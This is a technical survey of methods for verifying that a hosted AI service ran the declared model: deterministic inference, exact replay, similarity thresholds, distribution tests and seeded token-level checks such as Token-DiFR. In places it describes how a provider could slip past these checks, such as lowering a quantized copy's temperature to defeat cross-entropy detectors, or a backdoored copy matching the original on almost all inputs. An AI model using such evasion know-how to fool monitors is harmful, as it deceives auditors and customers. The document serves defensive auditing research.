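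Reasoning models gave inconsistent results in the study by Yuan and colleagues, who ran four small models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of up to 9 percent across the set-ups, so the gap between the best and the worst was larger. The test had only 30 problems, each worth more than three percentage points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 percent. The lengths of its AIME answers had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens, a difference that any comparison of the texts would detect.

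These set-ups differ in hardware as well as batch size, so they resemble the situation of a verifier who runs a downloaded copy of A on whatever GPUs are available. Computing in FP32, a 32-bit format, removed the variation on the competition problems and nearly all of it elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose keeping the weights in 16 bits and doing the calculations in 32. This makes divergence rarer but can't rule it out, because the results of 32-bit calculations are also rounded.

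### Fixing the order, and what it costs

A batch-invariant kernel directly addresses the problem of changing batches by adding in the same pattern however many requests there are. In the example above, it would always add in pairs and get 1010. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Batch invariance slows the model down, because a pattern of calculation that suits one request is inefficient for a hundred. In the same post, a job of 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work and announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Gond and colleagues found that the mode reduced SGLang's throughput, the number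 of tokens it produces per second, by 24 to 36 percent on a range of workloads. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 percent with vLLM, another serving program. Good engineering may reduce these losses a lot. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels of its V4 models.

In SGLang's mode, one customer who needs repeatable output slows down everyone in the batch. Gond and colleagues had eleven requests running at 931 tokens per second in total. When one of them required determinism, the total fell to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, confines the cost to the requests that ask for it:

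1. It processes the prompt of such a request separately from other customers' prompts, so the first output token is always the same.
2. It generates the next few dozen tokens in the ordinary fast way, in whatever batch happens to be running.
3. It runs the model over those tokens again in one parallel pass of a fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same every time.
4. It releases the tokens that agree, plus the next one from the checking pass, discards the rest and continues from there.

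Step 3 takes little time because the model can process known text in parallel (prefill) instead of producing it one token at a time. When one request in eleven was deterministic, LLM-42 ran at 911 tokens per second. More than half of the requests discarded nothing. In the worst workload, where every request was deterministic, the system recomputed about 11 percent of the tokens.

LLM-42 lets customers request determinism on individual calls, but for replay, the customer has to request it when making the original call. If the bank's verifier picks interactions at random months later, the bank needs to have requested and paid for determinism on every call that might be picked. Other customers of the same provider would not have to pay for it.

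CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels and fixes the shape of their input instead. It processes each prompt alone, then fills every batch up to a constant size, for example 256, with dummy entries. Because the batch size never changes, the kernel always adds in the same way. CoRun's throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than with batch-invariant kernels. However, padding wastes computation when few customers are active, and CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels with a single request and more than 64 slots. The evidence for its repeatability is a mathematical argument and a small test, with 32 prompts per model and at most eight output tokens each.

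None of these methods guarantees the same output on a different type of GPU or after a software update, and batch-invariant kernels alone don't guarantee it when the number of GPUs changes. Zhang and colleagues solve the problem of GPU count by doing all the additions in a fixed binary tree that spans the GPUs and has the same structure whether one or eight of them share the work. For differences in GPU type and software version, the remaining option is to keep both constant.

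#### EigenAI's pinned stack

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifiable inference service designed to give the same output when a request is repeated. It fixes the GPU type, driver, software image and seed, and uses kernels that add numbers in a set order. Operators put down a deposit, which they lose if a committee reruns a disputed request and gets different bytes. The service can't tolerate even occasional mismatches, because an honest operator could lose its deposit over one.

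The developers ran 1,000 prompts on two separate H100 machines, for 10,000 runs in all, and hashed the prompt, logits and tokens of each run. Every hash matched between the two H100s, but none matched between an A100 and an H100. This mismatch matters less to a verifier who only has text, because the logits differed by about one part in ten million, which is enough to change a hash but would rarely change a token. We can't tell from the hashes how many of the texts were the same.

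The deterministic kernels kept 95 to 98 percent of the throughput of NVIDIA's standard library on H100-class chips. This loss is much smaller than those reported for SGLang and vLLM, but it is for individual kernels, while the SGLang and vLLM figures are for a whole server with many customers. Alves and colleagues also found that faulty memory, a problem unrelated to the order of addition, changed results until they required operators to turn on error correction.

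### Recording the order instead

A provider may not want to change its kernels at all. Cankaya argues that it doesn't have to, because the order of addition follows from facts that the provider can write down. A verifier who knows them can repeat the rounding exactly. They are:

- the model of GPU;
- the exact weights, in the number format that the provider used;
- the way the provider divided the model among GPUs;
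- the versions of all the relevant software, including any custom kernels;
- the batch size at each pass through the model.

Only the batch size changes while the server is running, so the provider mostly just has to log that number for each pass. If the server mixes new prompts with half-finished answers in one batch, it also has to log their lengths. The verifier also needs the temperature and the other sampling settings.

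The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Badash and colleagues fed carefully chosen numbers to three generations of NVIDIA chips to work out how they round and add, then reproduced large matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor. Cankaya extended this kind of emulation to a complete pass through a small Qwen3 model, including the chips' approximations of functions such as the exponential. The emulator matched an A100 exactly over the whole model and matched individual blocks on L40, L40S and H100 chips.

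NVIDIA's library sometimes uses a proprietary kernel for very short inputs on the H100, and the emulator doesn't reproduce it. In one such case, 38 percent of the values in one step differed. The emulator also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading ones, although Cankaya expects that they need no new kinds of arithmetic. Emulation is also slow. Cankaya estimates that, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, checking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens every day would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many with the overhead of emulation. That is still practical for an auditor checking a sample, but not for one checking everything.

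Exact recomputation makes the comparison much more sensitive because the logits should match to the last bit, so rounding noise can't explain a mismatch. Without exact recomputation, a verifier can still compare logits approximately and catch some substitutions. When Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100, switching between two 4-bit formats of the same model caused differences more than 20 times as large as those from the change of GPU. The effect of changing the batch size, however, was indistinguishable from that of changing the GPU.

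All of this requires access to the logits, or at least to a record of the conditions. The bank has neither if its agent calls a closed model through an ordinary API.

### What a hosted service lets the user fix

Hosted models give customers much less control than these methods need. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards don't let customers choose the temperature, and OpenAI seems to be phasing out its seed setting. Even where a seed is available, it repeats the random draws but not the logits, which helps to explain why OpenAI promised only mostly consistent outputs.

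A service designed for replay can disclose the details a verifier needs. EigenAI's interface, for example, accepts requests in OpenAI's format and returns these details with each answer.

| What has to match | Typical closed hosted model | EigenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A fixed identifier, on the company's word | A model identifier in a signed receipt |
| Random draws | A seed on some models and interfaces | The seed, returned with the answer |
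| Batch size | Varies with traffic | Has no effect, because of the kernels |
| GPU type and software | Can change behind the same identifier | Returned with the answer |

The open serving programs have deterministic modes, so a company that hosts an open-weight model could offer one. In January 2026, Gond and colleagues thought that deterministic inference was still largely limited to debugging and verification. They suspected this was because fast batch-invariant kernels must be developed and maintained for each model and type of hardware. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier tests in which every hosted model's output varied between runs at settings that should have been deterministic. Zhou also measured nine hosted models and found imperfect repeatability, which differed greatly between models.

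For most closed models, the bank can't reasonably insist on identical output, and an honest operator who promised Zhou's full level would probably break that promise. The verifier has to allow some difference, and a carefully chosen substitute model can stay within that limit. With an open-weight model, the bank could require the firm to use a provider that runs a deterministic mode and to record the GPU type and software image with every call.

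### Can anyone keep this up?

It is easier to show that a model's output is repeatable on one set of machines than to keep it repeatable for years. In a comment on Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a reader objected that exact replay works only if every part of the system supports it, including the serving program, maths libraries, compiler and every custom kernel. Much of this is closed vendor code, and any update can break exact replay without anyone noticing. Operators would have to freeze everything or keep retesting it indefinitely, a burden that would fall on honest users as well as cheats.

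Cankaya replied that inference on unchanged hardware and software is normally deterministic already. The provider only has to avoid the few kernels that add numbers in a random order, and to record the rest. It doesn't have to freeze anything, because it can log each new version. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the one before and a spot check that takes little compute is harder to design.

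The reply seems right about speed, and replaying an agent's calls involves only inference. It is less convincing about maintenance, since much of that work moves from the provider to the verifier. Someone has to archive every software image the provider has used, for as long as the bank may want to look back, and keep either the old GPUs or an emulator that is updated for new ones. The emulator also depends on details that change. Cankaya had to catalogue which kernel NVIDIA's library uses for each matrix size on each GPU model, and one common operation adds its numbers differently in different versions of PyTorch, the underlying framework. An auditor who serves many banks could spread the cost of this work. A single bank would probably do better to rent the same type of GPU and run the archived image on it, if the provider will hand the image over.

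## Comparing the text of two outputs

A verifier who replays a closed model through an ordinary API usually gets back only text. For the compliance agent's final report, the verifier then compares the recorded y₃ with a new version from model A. The two will often differ even if the firm is honest, so the verifier has to score their similarity and decide which scores are too low.

### Four similarity scores

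In symbols, the CharMatch score that Zhou's ReplayVerify uses is:

CharMatch(a, b) = (number of positions i where a_i = b_i) / max(|a|, |b|)

Here |a| is the length of text a in characters. Suppose the record contains "9 September" and the replay produces "8 September". Ten of the eleven positions match, so the score is 0.91, which would pass the 0.85 threshold from the pipeline test even though the date is wrong. If the replay produces "09 September" instead, the date is right, but the extra zero shifts every later character one place to the right. None of the 12 positions match, so the score is 0.

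Zhou also uses three measures that don't depend on exact position. Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. It ignores word order, so "flag the purchase, not the sale" and "flag the sale, not the purchase" get a perfect 1. TF-IDF cosine gives each word a weight, which is higher if the word is frequent in the text but rare in other texts, and then compares the two lists of weights u and v:

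cosine(u, v) = Σ u_i v_i / (√Σ u_i² · √Σ v_i²)

Character n-gram cosine applies the same formula to counts of every run of three, four or five characters. "9 September" contains 24 such runs, all of which appear among the 27 in "09 September". The score is therefore 24/√(24 × 27) ≈ 0.94.

| Record and replay | CharMatch | Jaccard | Character n-gram cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "9 September" and "8 September" | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
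| "9 September" and "09 September" | 0 | 0.33 | 0.94 |

Only the n-gram score ranks the pair with the same date higher, and only slightly. None of the four scores measures meaning. If two long reports are identical except that one leaves out a "not" near the end, all four scores will be close to 1.

Zhou's combined rule flags an output if any of the four measures is low. A substitute then has to resemble A on all four measures, which is harder. But an honest report with one extra character near the top will fail on CharMatch even if it scores well on the other three. The combined rule therefore raises at least as many false alarms as the measure that raises the most on its own.

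### The experiment with nine models

Zhou tested the measures in two rounds, both at temperature zero. The first used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 105 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. Sonnet 4 answered each prompt five times, giving ten pairs per prompt and 1,050 in all. The average CharMatch for these pairs was 0.627, but the median was 0.975, and 46 percent of the pairs were identical. Two answers to the same prompt tended to be either nearly the same or heavily reworded, as one would expect if a single early token causes most of the difference.

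This round doesn't support the strict threshold for code. Zhou describes code-writing agents as perfectly repeatable and sets θ = 0.98 for them. But only 51 percent of Sonnet 4's pairs of code answers were identical, and the average CharMatch across all pairs was 0.672. That average means at most 69 percent of the pairs could have reached 0.98, so between 31 and 49 percent of honest code replays would have failed.

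The second round covered nine models from seven providers and six kinds of task: code, JSON (a structured data format), mathematics, prose, creative writing and general knowledge. The models differed greatly in how consistently they reproduced their own outputs.

| Model | Average CharMatch with itself | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 | 0.088 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 | 0.273 |
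| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 | 0.335 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 | 0.363 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 | 0.360 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 | 0.343 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 | 0.397 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 | 0.271 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 | 0.233 |

The average over all nine was 0.538. Answers from different providers' models to the same prompt averaged 0.114. The first version of the paper put the spread between Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 at more than an order of magnitude, and the second version corrects this to a factor of 5.8.

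The stated counts don't fit the stated design. Nine models answering 100 prompts ten times each would take 9,000 calls, but Zhou reports 5,400. The paper also reports 15,120 comparisons, of which 10,800 are between answers from the same model. Ten answers can be paired in 45 ways, so the stated design would allow 40,500 same-model comparisons. The remaining 4,320 comparisons amount to 120 for each of the 36 possible pairs of models, which doesn't divide evenly among 100 prompts. Sixty prompts would fit every number if only some of the possible pairs of answers were compared. The discrepancy probably matters little for the averages. But the experiment used only 60 to 100 prompts, and comparisons on the same prompt are related, so it provides much less evidence than 15,120 independent comparisons would.

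Other details also limit how far the figures apply to the bank. Zhou reached the models through OpenRouter, which can send requests for an open-weight model to different hosts, so part of the variation in Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi may come from differences between hosts. The scores also depend heavily on the prompts, since Sonnet 4 averaged 0.627 in one round and 0.823 in the other. All nine models date from early 2026 or before. A bank checking a current model should measure that model's repeatability itself, on prompts like those it uses.

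### Choosing a threshold

A threshold on any of these scores can produce false alarms and misses. Youden's J combines the two in one number:

J = (honest pass rate) − (substitute's pass rate) = 1 − (false-alarm rate) − (miss rate)

A perfect test has J = 1, and a coin toss has J = 0. For each measure, Zhou pooled the data from all nine models and chose the threshold with the highest J.

| Measure | Same model, average | Different providers, average | Best threshold | J | False-alarm rate plus miss rate |
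|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharMatch | 0.538 | 0.114 | 0.146 | 0.572 | 43% |
| Jaccard | 0.710 | 0.321 | 0.408 | 0.592 | 41% |
| Character n-gram cosine | 0.871 | 0.640 | 0.809 | 0.538 | 46% |
| TF-IDF cosine | 0.839 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.466 | 53% |

The two CharMatch averages differ by 1.36 standard deviations, which statisticians would call a large effect, but the gap is too small for judging single outputs. If the scores followed two bell curves that far apart, the best cut-off would misjudge about a quarter of each group.

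It is less clear how the 43 percent for CharMatch splits between false alarms and misses. According to the second version of the paper, no more than about 2 percent of substitutes' outputs pass a threshold such as 0.15. If that is right, the honest pass rate is at most about 0.02 + 0.572 = 0.592, so at least about 41 percent of honest replays fail. An honest firm would then pass five checks in a row at most about 7 percent of the time.

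The 2 percent miss rate is probably too low, though. JSON answers from different providers had an average CharMatch of 0.299, because the format makes them look alike. For the average to be that high, at least 18 percent of the JSON pairs must have passed the 0.146 threshold, even if every passing pair matched perfectly and every failing pair fell just short. About a sixth of the prompts asked for JSON, so those pairs alone would put the overall miss rate at around 3 percent.

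The reported F1 score disagrees with the 2 percent by much more. F1 is calculated as follows:

F1 = 2P / (2P + F + M)

P is the number of same-model pairs that pass, F the number of same-model pairs that fail, and M the number of different-model pairs that pass. With 41 percent false alarms and 2 percent misses, F1 would be about 0.74, but Zhou reports 0.873. That figure fits roughly 14 percent false alarms and 29 percent misses, if it comes from the same threshold and the same pairs. So the verifier either flags two in five honest replays or passes more than a quarter of the substitutes' outputs, and the published numbers are not enough to determine which.

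The threshold for prose is lower still, at 0.10. Zhou defends it by saying outputs from different models never scored above 0.089. That can't be true of the nine-model round, where such outputs averaged 0.114. The 0.089 may come from the first round, which involved only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. JSON raises the average, and four of the six kinds of task had averages below 0.10 across providers. But a threshold so close to the average score of a wrong model will let many wrong models pass.

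### What the pooled figures hide

A verifier checks one declared model, so it needs that model's own false-alarm rate rather than a single rate for all nine. Haiku 4.5's average and standard deviation imply that at most about 1 percent of its honest replays fall below 0.146. For Kimi K2.5, a similar calculation gives at least 24 percent, and the true figure is probably much higher.

The verifier can use a much stricter threshold when the model is very repeatable. Raising θ to 0.5 would fail at most 3 percent of honest Haiku 4.5 replays, while Sonnet 4's answers scored only 0.192 on average when compared with Haiku's. No threshold helps much for Kimi K2.5, because its honest answers mostly differ from each other as much as answers from two different models do.

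Zhou argues that even Kimi K2.5 remains distinguishable, since 0.169 is more than 0.114. But that is a difference between averages, and one replay of one report gives almost no evidence of which model wrote it. The gap is 0.055, and Kimi's standard deviation is more than four times as large. A verifier could detect such a gap by averaging over many prompts. About 70 independent replays would reduce the standard error of Kimi's average to half the gap.

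The pooled figures also compare a model's similarity to itself only with its similarity to other providers' models, so they leave out what may be the most likely swap, in which a firm cuts costs by moving to a smaller model from the same provider. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had an average similarity of 0.251, well above the supposedly best threshold of 0.146. None of the nine models is a quantized or fine-tuned copy of another, and such a copy would presumably match the original even more closely. A copy with a backdoor that makes it misbehave only on rare inputs could match the original on almost all inputs.

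For the bank, comparing texts can work reasonably well if model A produces nearly the same output each time it runs on the same input, the outputs are short, and the verifier has calibrated the threshold on A and on plausible substitutes. With a reasoning model that writes long reports, a low similarity score is very weak evidence against the firm.

### Testing a service with many outputs

If single outputs vary too much, the verifier can collect many and ask whether, as a group, they look like model A's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard problem in statistics, that of deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. The auditor sends each of a set of prompts several times to the service and several times to a trusted copy of A. The test then computes a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

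D = S(A, A) + S(X, X) − 2 · S(A, X)

S(A, A) is the average similarity between two of A's answers to the same prompt. S(X, X) is the same average for two of the service's answers, and S(A, X) is the average for one answer from each. The similarity measure that worked best counts matching positions, much like CharMatch.

Suppose A's answers match each other at 17 percent of positions, and so do the service's. If the service runs another model and its answers match A's at only 11 percent, then D = 0.17 + 0.17 − 0.22 = 0.12. If the service runs A, all three similarities are about 17 percent and D is about zero. The main fault of a fixed CharMatch threshold is that it can flag a service just because its model is erratic. D corrects this because an erratic model lowers all three similarities together.

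The auditor still needs to know whether 0.12 could arise by chance. To test this, the auditor can shuffle all the answers to each prompt into two random groups, compute D again, and repeat this many times. If the real D is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the auditor rejects the claim that the service runs A, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia, an average of ten answers per prompt and at most 50 tokens per answer. Against quantized and watermarked copies of five open models, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 percent. In a harder version that compared characters rather than tokens, it detected every swap between unrelated models. Its power was lower for related models, at 75 percent when Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 3.1 70B.

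They then audited 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released, and some differed more than a completely different model's would have. A provider that handles the sampling settings wrongly will also fail the test, so these results don't prove that anybody cheated.

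*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later applied the same test to quantized copies of smaller models, with less encouraging results. The test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05, which is about what guessing would achieve at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The distance between two deployments of the same model could also be quite large, even at a reputable provider, because they ran the model on different software. Before using the test against a provider, a verifier should therefore measure the distance between honest deployments.

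#### One answer per prompt

Sending the same odd prompts over and over may also tip off the provider. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service and can use ordinary prompts. It works like this:

1. The auditor sends a prompt to the service once and keeps the answer.
2. The auditor generates many answers to that prompt from a local copy of A, typically 100.
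3. Each answer gets a score. For every token in it, the auditor looks up the token's rank among A's predictions, where rank 1 is the token that A considers most likely, and averages the logarithms of the ranks.
4. The auditor records the share of A's answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
5. The auditor repeats this for other prompts and looks at the shares together.

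An answer whose tokens have ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.27. If 37 of A's 100 answers score lower, the share is 0.37. When the service runs A, its answer is another draw from the same distribution, so the share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A substitute that favours words to which A assigns lower probability will produce shares clustered near 1.

To measure the bunching, Zhu and colleagues sort the n shares from lowest to highest, call them r₁ to r_n, and compute the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

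ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

With four prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are close to these and give ω² ≈ 0.02. Shares of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61. The auditor rejects the claim if there is less than a 5 percent chance that uniformly random shares would give an ω² at least as large as the one observed.

In every setting Zhu and colleagues tried, this test detected substitutes more often than the maximum mean discrepancy did with the same number of calls to the service. The settings included quantization, fine-tuning, a hidden system prompt that disabled safeguards, and complete replacement of the model. To choose the score, they compared average log-rank with four alternatives, including the plain probability of the answer. Average log-rank was the best at distinguishing a 9-billion-parameter Gemma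 model from its 4-bit copy.

#### From the service back to the record

The maximum mean discrepancy test requires only text, so an auditor can use it on a closed model by taking A's reference answers from the same API at an earlier date. As with replay, this would reveal only a change since that date. The test also requires several answers to each prompt, and the bank's records contain only one. The rank-based test can work with one answer per prompt, so a verifier could apply it to a few hundred recorded calls. But computing the ranks requires A's logits, which in practice means A must have open weights.

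Neither test can tell the bank whether A wrote the report on the Harrow purchase. A share of 0.97 for that report in the rank-based test would be suspicious but not conclusive, because A itself produces a share at least that high three times in a hundred. The evidence comes from the pattern over many outputs, and the firm could have used B for this one report without noticeably changing it. Fresh queries also test what the service runs today, while the bank wants to know what it ran in September.

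Comparing texts is difficult partly because the declared model could plausibly give many different answers to the same prompt. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that a test of distributions accepts any of these answers, whereas fixing the random seed leaves the provider almost no choice of what to write.

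## Comparing tokens under a shared random seed

A verifier who knows the seed and has A's weights can work out which token A should have picked at each position of the recorded report, because the seed fixes the random draws. One report then provides hundreds of small tests, which is much better than comparing two finished texts to get a single similarity score.

### Picking a token with seeded noise

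A program can pick each token by drawing one number between 0 and 1. Most modern serving programs, including vLLM, use the Gumbel-max method instead because it is more efficient on GPUs, according to Karvonen and colleagues. It adds separate random noise to the logit of every token and picks the token with the highest total:

s_i = z_i + T · g_i

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and g_i is the noise. The program computes the noise as g_i = −ln(−ln u_i), where u_i is a random number between 0 and 1 that depends on the seed. This is called Gumbel noise, and it makes the program select each token with exactly its ordinary probability. With logits of 2 and 1 at T = 1, for example, the first token beats the second 73 percent of the time, which is the ratio 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.24).

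Suppose model A has written "The purchase" and three tokens could come next, at T = 1:

| Token | Logit z | Random number u | Noise g | Total s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "breached" | 2 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 1.81 |
| "violated" | 1 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| "broke" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

A picks "violated". It would pick "breached" with 67 percent of seeds, but with this seed the score for "breached" is 0.69 lower than the score for "violated", so a rounding difference of 0.01 in the logits would not change the result.

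### Scoring the recorded tokens

Token-DiFR (short for Token-Divergence-From-Reference), the main method in the paper by Karvonen and colleagues, measures how far each recorded token falls short of the winner:

1. The verifier joins the recorded input and output and runs A over the whole text in one parallel pass (prefill). This gives A's logits at every position.
2. The verifier regenerates the noise from the seed and adds it to the logits.
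3. At each position, the verifier subtracts the recorded token's total from the winner's: δ = s_winner − s_recorded.
4. The verifier caps very large values of δ, averages them over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

If the recorded token is "violated", δ is 0. For "breached", δ = 2.50 − 1.81 = 0.69, and for "broke" it is 2.13. "Breached" is A's most likely word, so it looks suspicious only with the seed. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B honestly, only about one token in a thousand had a δ above 0.15. A long honest report will occasionally contain such a token, so a single one proves little, and the method relies on the average across tokens.

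The cap matters because many services restrict sampling to a shortlist, such as the 50 most likely tokens. A recorded token that isn't on the verifier's shortlist could not have been selected in the verifier's replay, so its δ is infinite, and the cap replaces this with a large finite number. At temperature zero the noise term disappears, so the verifier needs no seed, and δ is the gap between the highest logit and the recorded token's logit.

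Programs that draw one random number per token need a different score. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the second token is chosen if the draw lies between about 0.67 and 0.91. If the draw was 0.70 and the record shows the first token, the draw missed that token's interval by only about 0.03, which rounding might explain. If the record shows the third token, the miss is 0.21. Karvonen and colleagues center a bell curve on the draw, as wide as the expected numerical noise, and measure how much of it falls inside the recorded token's interval.

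### One early difference no longer spoils the rest

In step 1 the verifier always feeds in the recorded text. If A would have written "breached" where the record has "violated", the verifier notes the shortfall at that position and then checks what A would have written after "violated". The early difference therefore doesn't lower the later scores, whereas with CharMatch it would.

Suppose the record held one of the eight answers about Richard Feynman that diverged from the rest at token 103. Token-DiFR would measure only a small gap there, because two continuations were nearly tied, and would then test the remaining 897 tokens. Long outputs help this kind of check because it can keep testing tokens after a divergence.

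Token-DiFR thus checks each token by the same rule the bank's verifier uses for each model call. Because the input to call 3 contains the first two calls and their outputs, one pass over x₃ and y₃ could check all three calls. This works only if the earlier calls appear in x₃ as exactly the tokens the model originally read and wrote.

Prefill also lets the check take less GPU time than the original generation. To generate text, a GPU has to load the model's weights from memory for every new token, but in prefill it loads them once for many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues put prefill's throughput at three to five times that of generation. The difference is smaller for a 50-token tool call after a 10,000-token prompt, because reading the prompt is most of the work in both generation and checking.

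### How many tokens it takes

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 prompts in nine configurations. The declared set-up used 16-bit weights, a temperature of 1 and a fixed seed on an H200 GPU. Four configurations were honest variations in the GPU type, the number of GPUs or the serving software. The other four broke the declaration by using 4-bit weights, an 8-bit attention cache (the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens), a temperature of 1.1 or the wrong seed. The paper reports about a million tokens per configuration, which would require nearly every answer to reach the 512-token limit, but its tables list between 0.4 and 0.8 million.

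The table shows how often the recorded token was the one the verifier would have picked.

| How the provider produced the text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| As declared, on an H200 like the verifier's | 99% | 99.9% |
| As declared, on an A100 | 99% | 97% |
| As declared, with Hugging Face's software | 99% | 95% |
| 8-bit attention cache | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 93% |
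| Wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98 percent of tokens match when the provider is honest, though the rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B is slightly lower. Most tokens match even with the wrong seed, because at most positions one token has nearly all the probability and the sampling noise makes no difference. For the same reason, a 4-bit copy agrees with the original on more than 90 percent of tokens. The verifier needs a fairly long text to detect the copy from the remaining tokens.

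The paper measures detection by AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. AUC is the probability that a batch of tokens from the 4-bit copy scores higher than a batch from the honest model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, AUC was 0.53 with one token per batch, 0.978 with 100 and 0.9993 with 300.

A stricter measure, suited to a verifier who wants to avoid accusing honest providers, counts only thresholds with at most 1 percent false alarms. It was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000. If the paper scales the measure in the usual way, 0.977 means that the verifier would detect about 95 percent of the copy's batches on average across those thresholds. The 8-bit attention cache was harder to detect, scoring 0.93 at 3,000 tokens and 1.000 at 10,000.

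These figures are probably optimistic for a single report. Karvonen and colleagues drew each batch at random from tokens across all the answers. Three hundred consecutive tokens from one report share a subject and style and may include long stretches where the next token is nearly certain, so they are likely to provide less evidence. Karvonen and colleagues also note that testing a batch of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens checks the batch as a whole, not each text in it. A verifier could pool the compliance agent's calls over a week to see whether the firm ran a 4-bit copy of A, but a single 50-token database query would provide very little evidence.

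None of the nine configurations replaced the model with an unrelated one, the swap the bank fears most. Such a swap should be easier to detect than a 4-bit copy, because an unrelated model's tokens differ from A's at many more positions.

#### A cheaper score without the seed

Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that A gives to each recorded token. Computing it requires A's weights but not the seed. Detecting quantization this way takes about five to ten times as many tokens as with Token-DiFR, and a dishonest provider can defeat the test by adjusting the temperature. Qwen3-8B's average cross-entropy was 0.38 when the provider ran it honestly and 0.40 for a 4-bit copy. Lowering the copy's temperature from 1.0 to 0.89 reduced its average to 0.37, and detectors based on cross-entropy then did little better than chance. The copy's average δ rose slightly, from 0.05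 to 0.06, compared with less than 0.005 when the provider ran the model honestly.

Cross-entropy was still better at detecting one of the simplest deviations, a temperature of 1.1. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled several kinds of hardware for Qwen3-30B-A3B, Token-DiFR could not reliably detect this change, even with 10,000 tokens. Cross-entropy could, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Both scores use the same logits, so a verifier can compute both with little extra computation.

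How δ is averaged also affects detection. In another test, the sampler ignored the logits for 1 percent of tokens and picked one of the two most likely at random. The ordinary average did not detect this in the pooled Qwen3-30B-A3B data, but an average that set all but the most extreme values of δ to zero detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues mention a real sampler fault at Anthropic that lasted for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

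### When honest hardware varies

Qwen3-30B-A3B was difficult to check because the number of matching tokens varied among honest set-ups. The verifier ran vLLM on an H200. Fewer tokens matched when the provider ran the same weights with Hugging Face's software than when it used vLLM with an 8-bit cache. A threshold loose enough to pass the Hugging Face set-up would therefore also tend to pass the one with the 8-bit cache.

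Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this model because those runs produced differences as large as those from an 8-bit cache, which they considered too large to count as noise. They admit that what counts as noise is a judgement for the user. With those runs included, the 8-bit cache was hard to detect, but the 4-bit copy and the wrong seed were still easy to detect. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, the method detected every deviation within a few thousand tokens. The two smaller models gave nearly the same results whatever the hardware.

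A bank could therefore write the permitted GPU types and serving software into the contract and calibrate the threshold on those alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the simpler rule of running A with a small change the customer would tolerate, such as an 8-bit cache, and flagging anything that scores worse. If the provider logs the conditions that Cankaya's exact recomputation requires, the verifier needs no tolerance.

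### An audit of five providers

At temperature zero, an outsider can use the method without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent the same 2,000 prompts to five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B and collected about half a million tokens from each. They then compared the services' average scores with those of their own copies of the model, run at several levels of precision.

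Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit model and the model with an 8-bit cache, which fits the nearly 16-bit service it advertised. SiliconFlow's was close to that of the 8-bit weights it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template (the fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends) with an older system prompt. Karvonen and colleagues think this probably explains much of the difference, and they do not claim that any of the three served a worse model.

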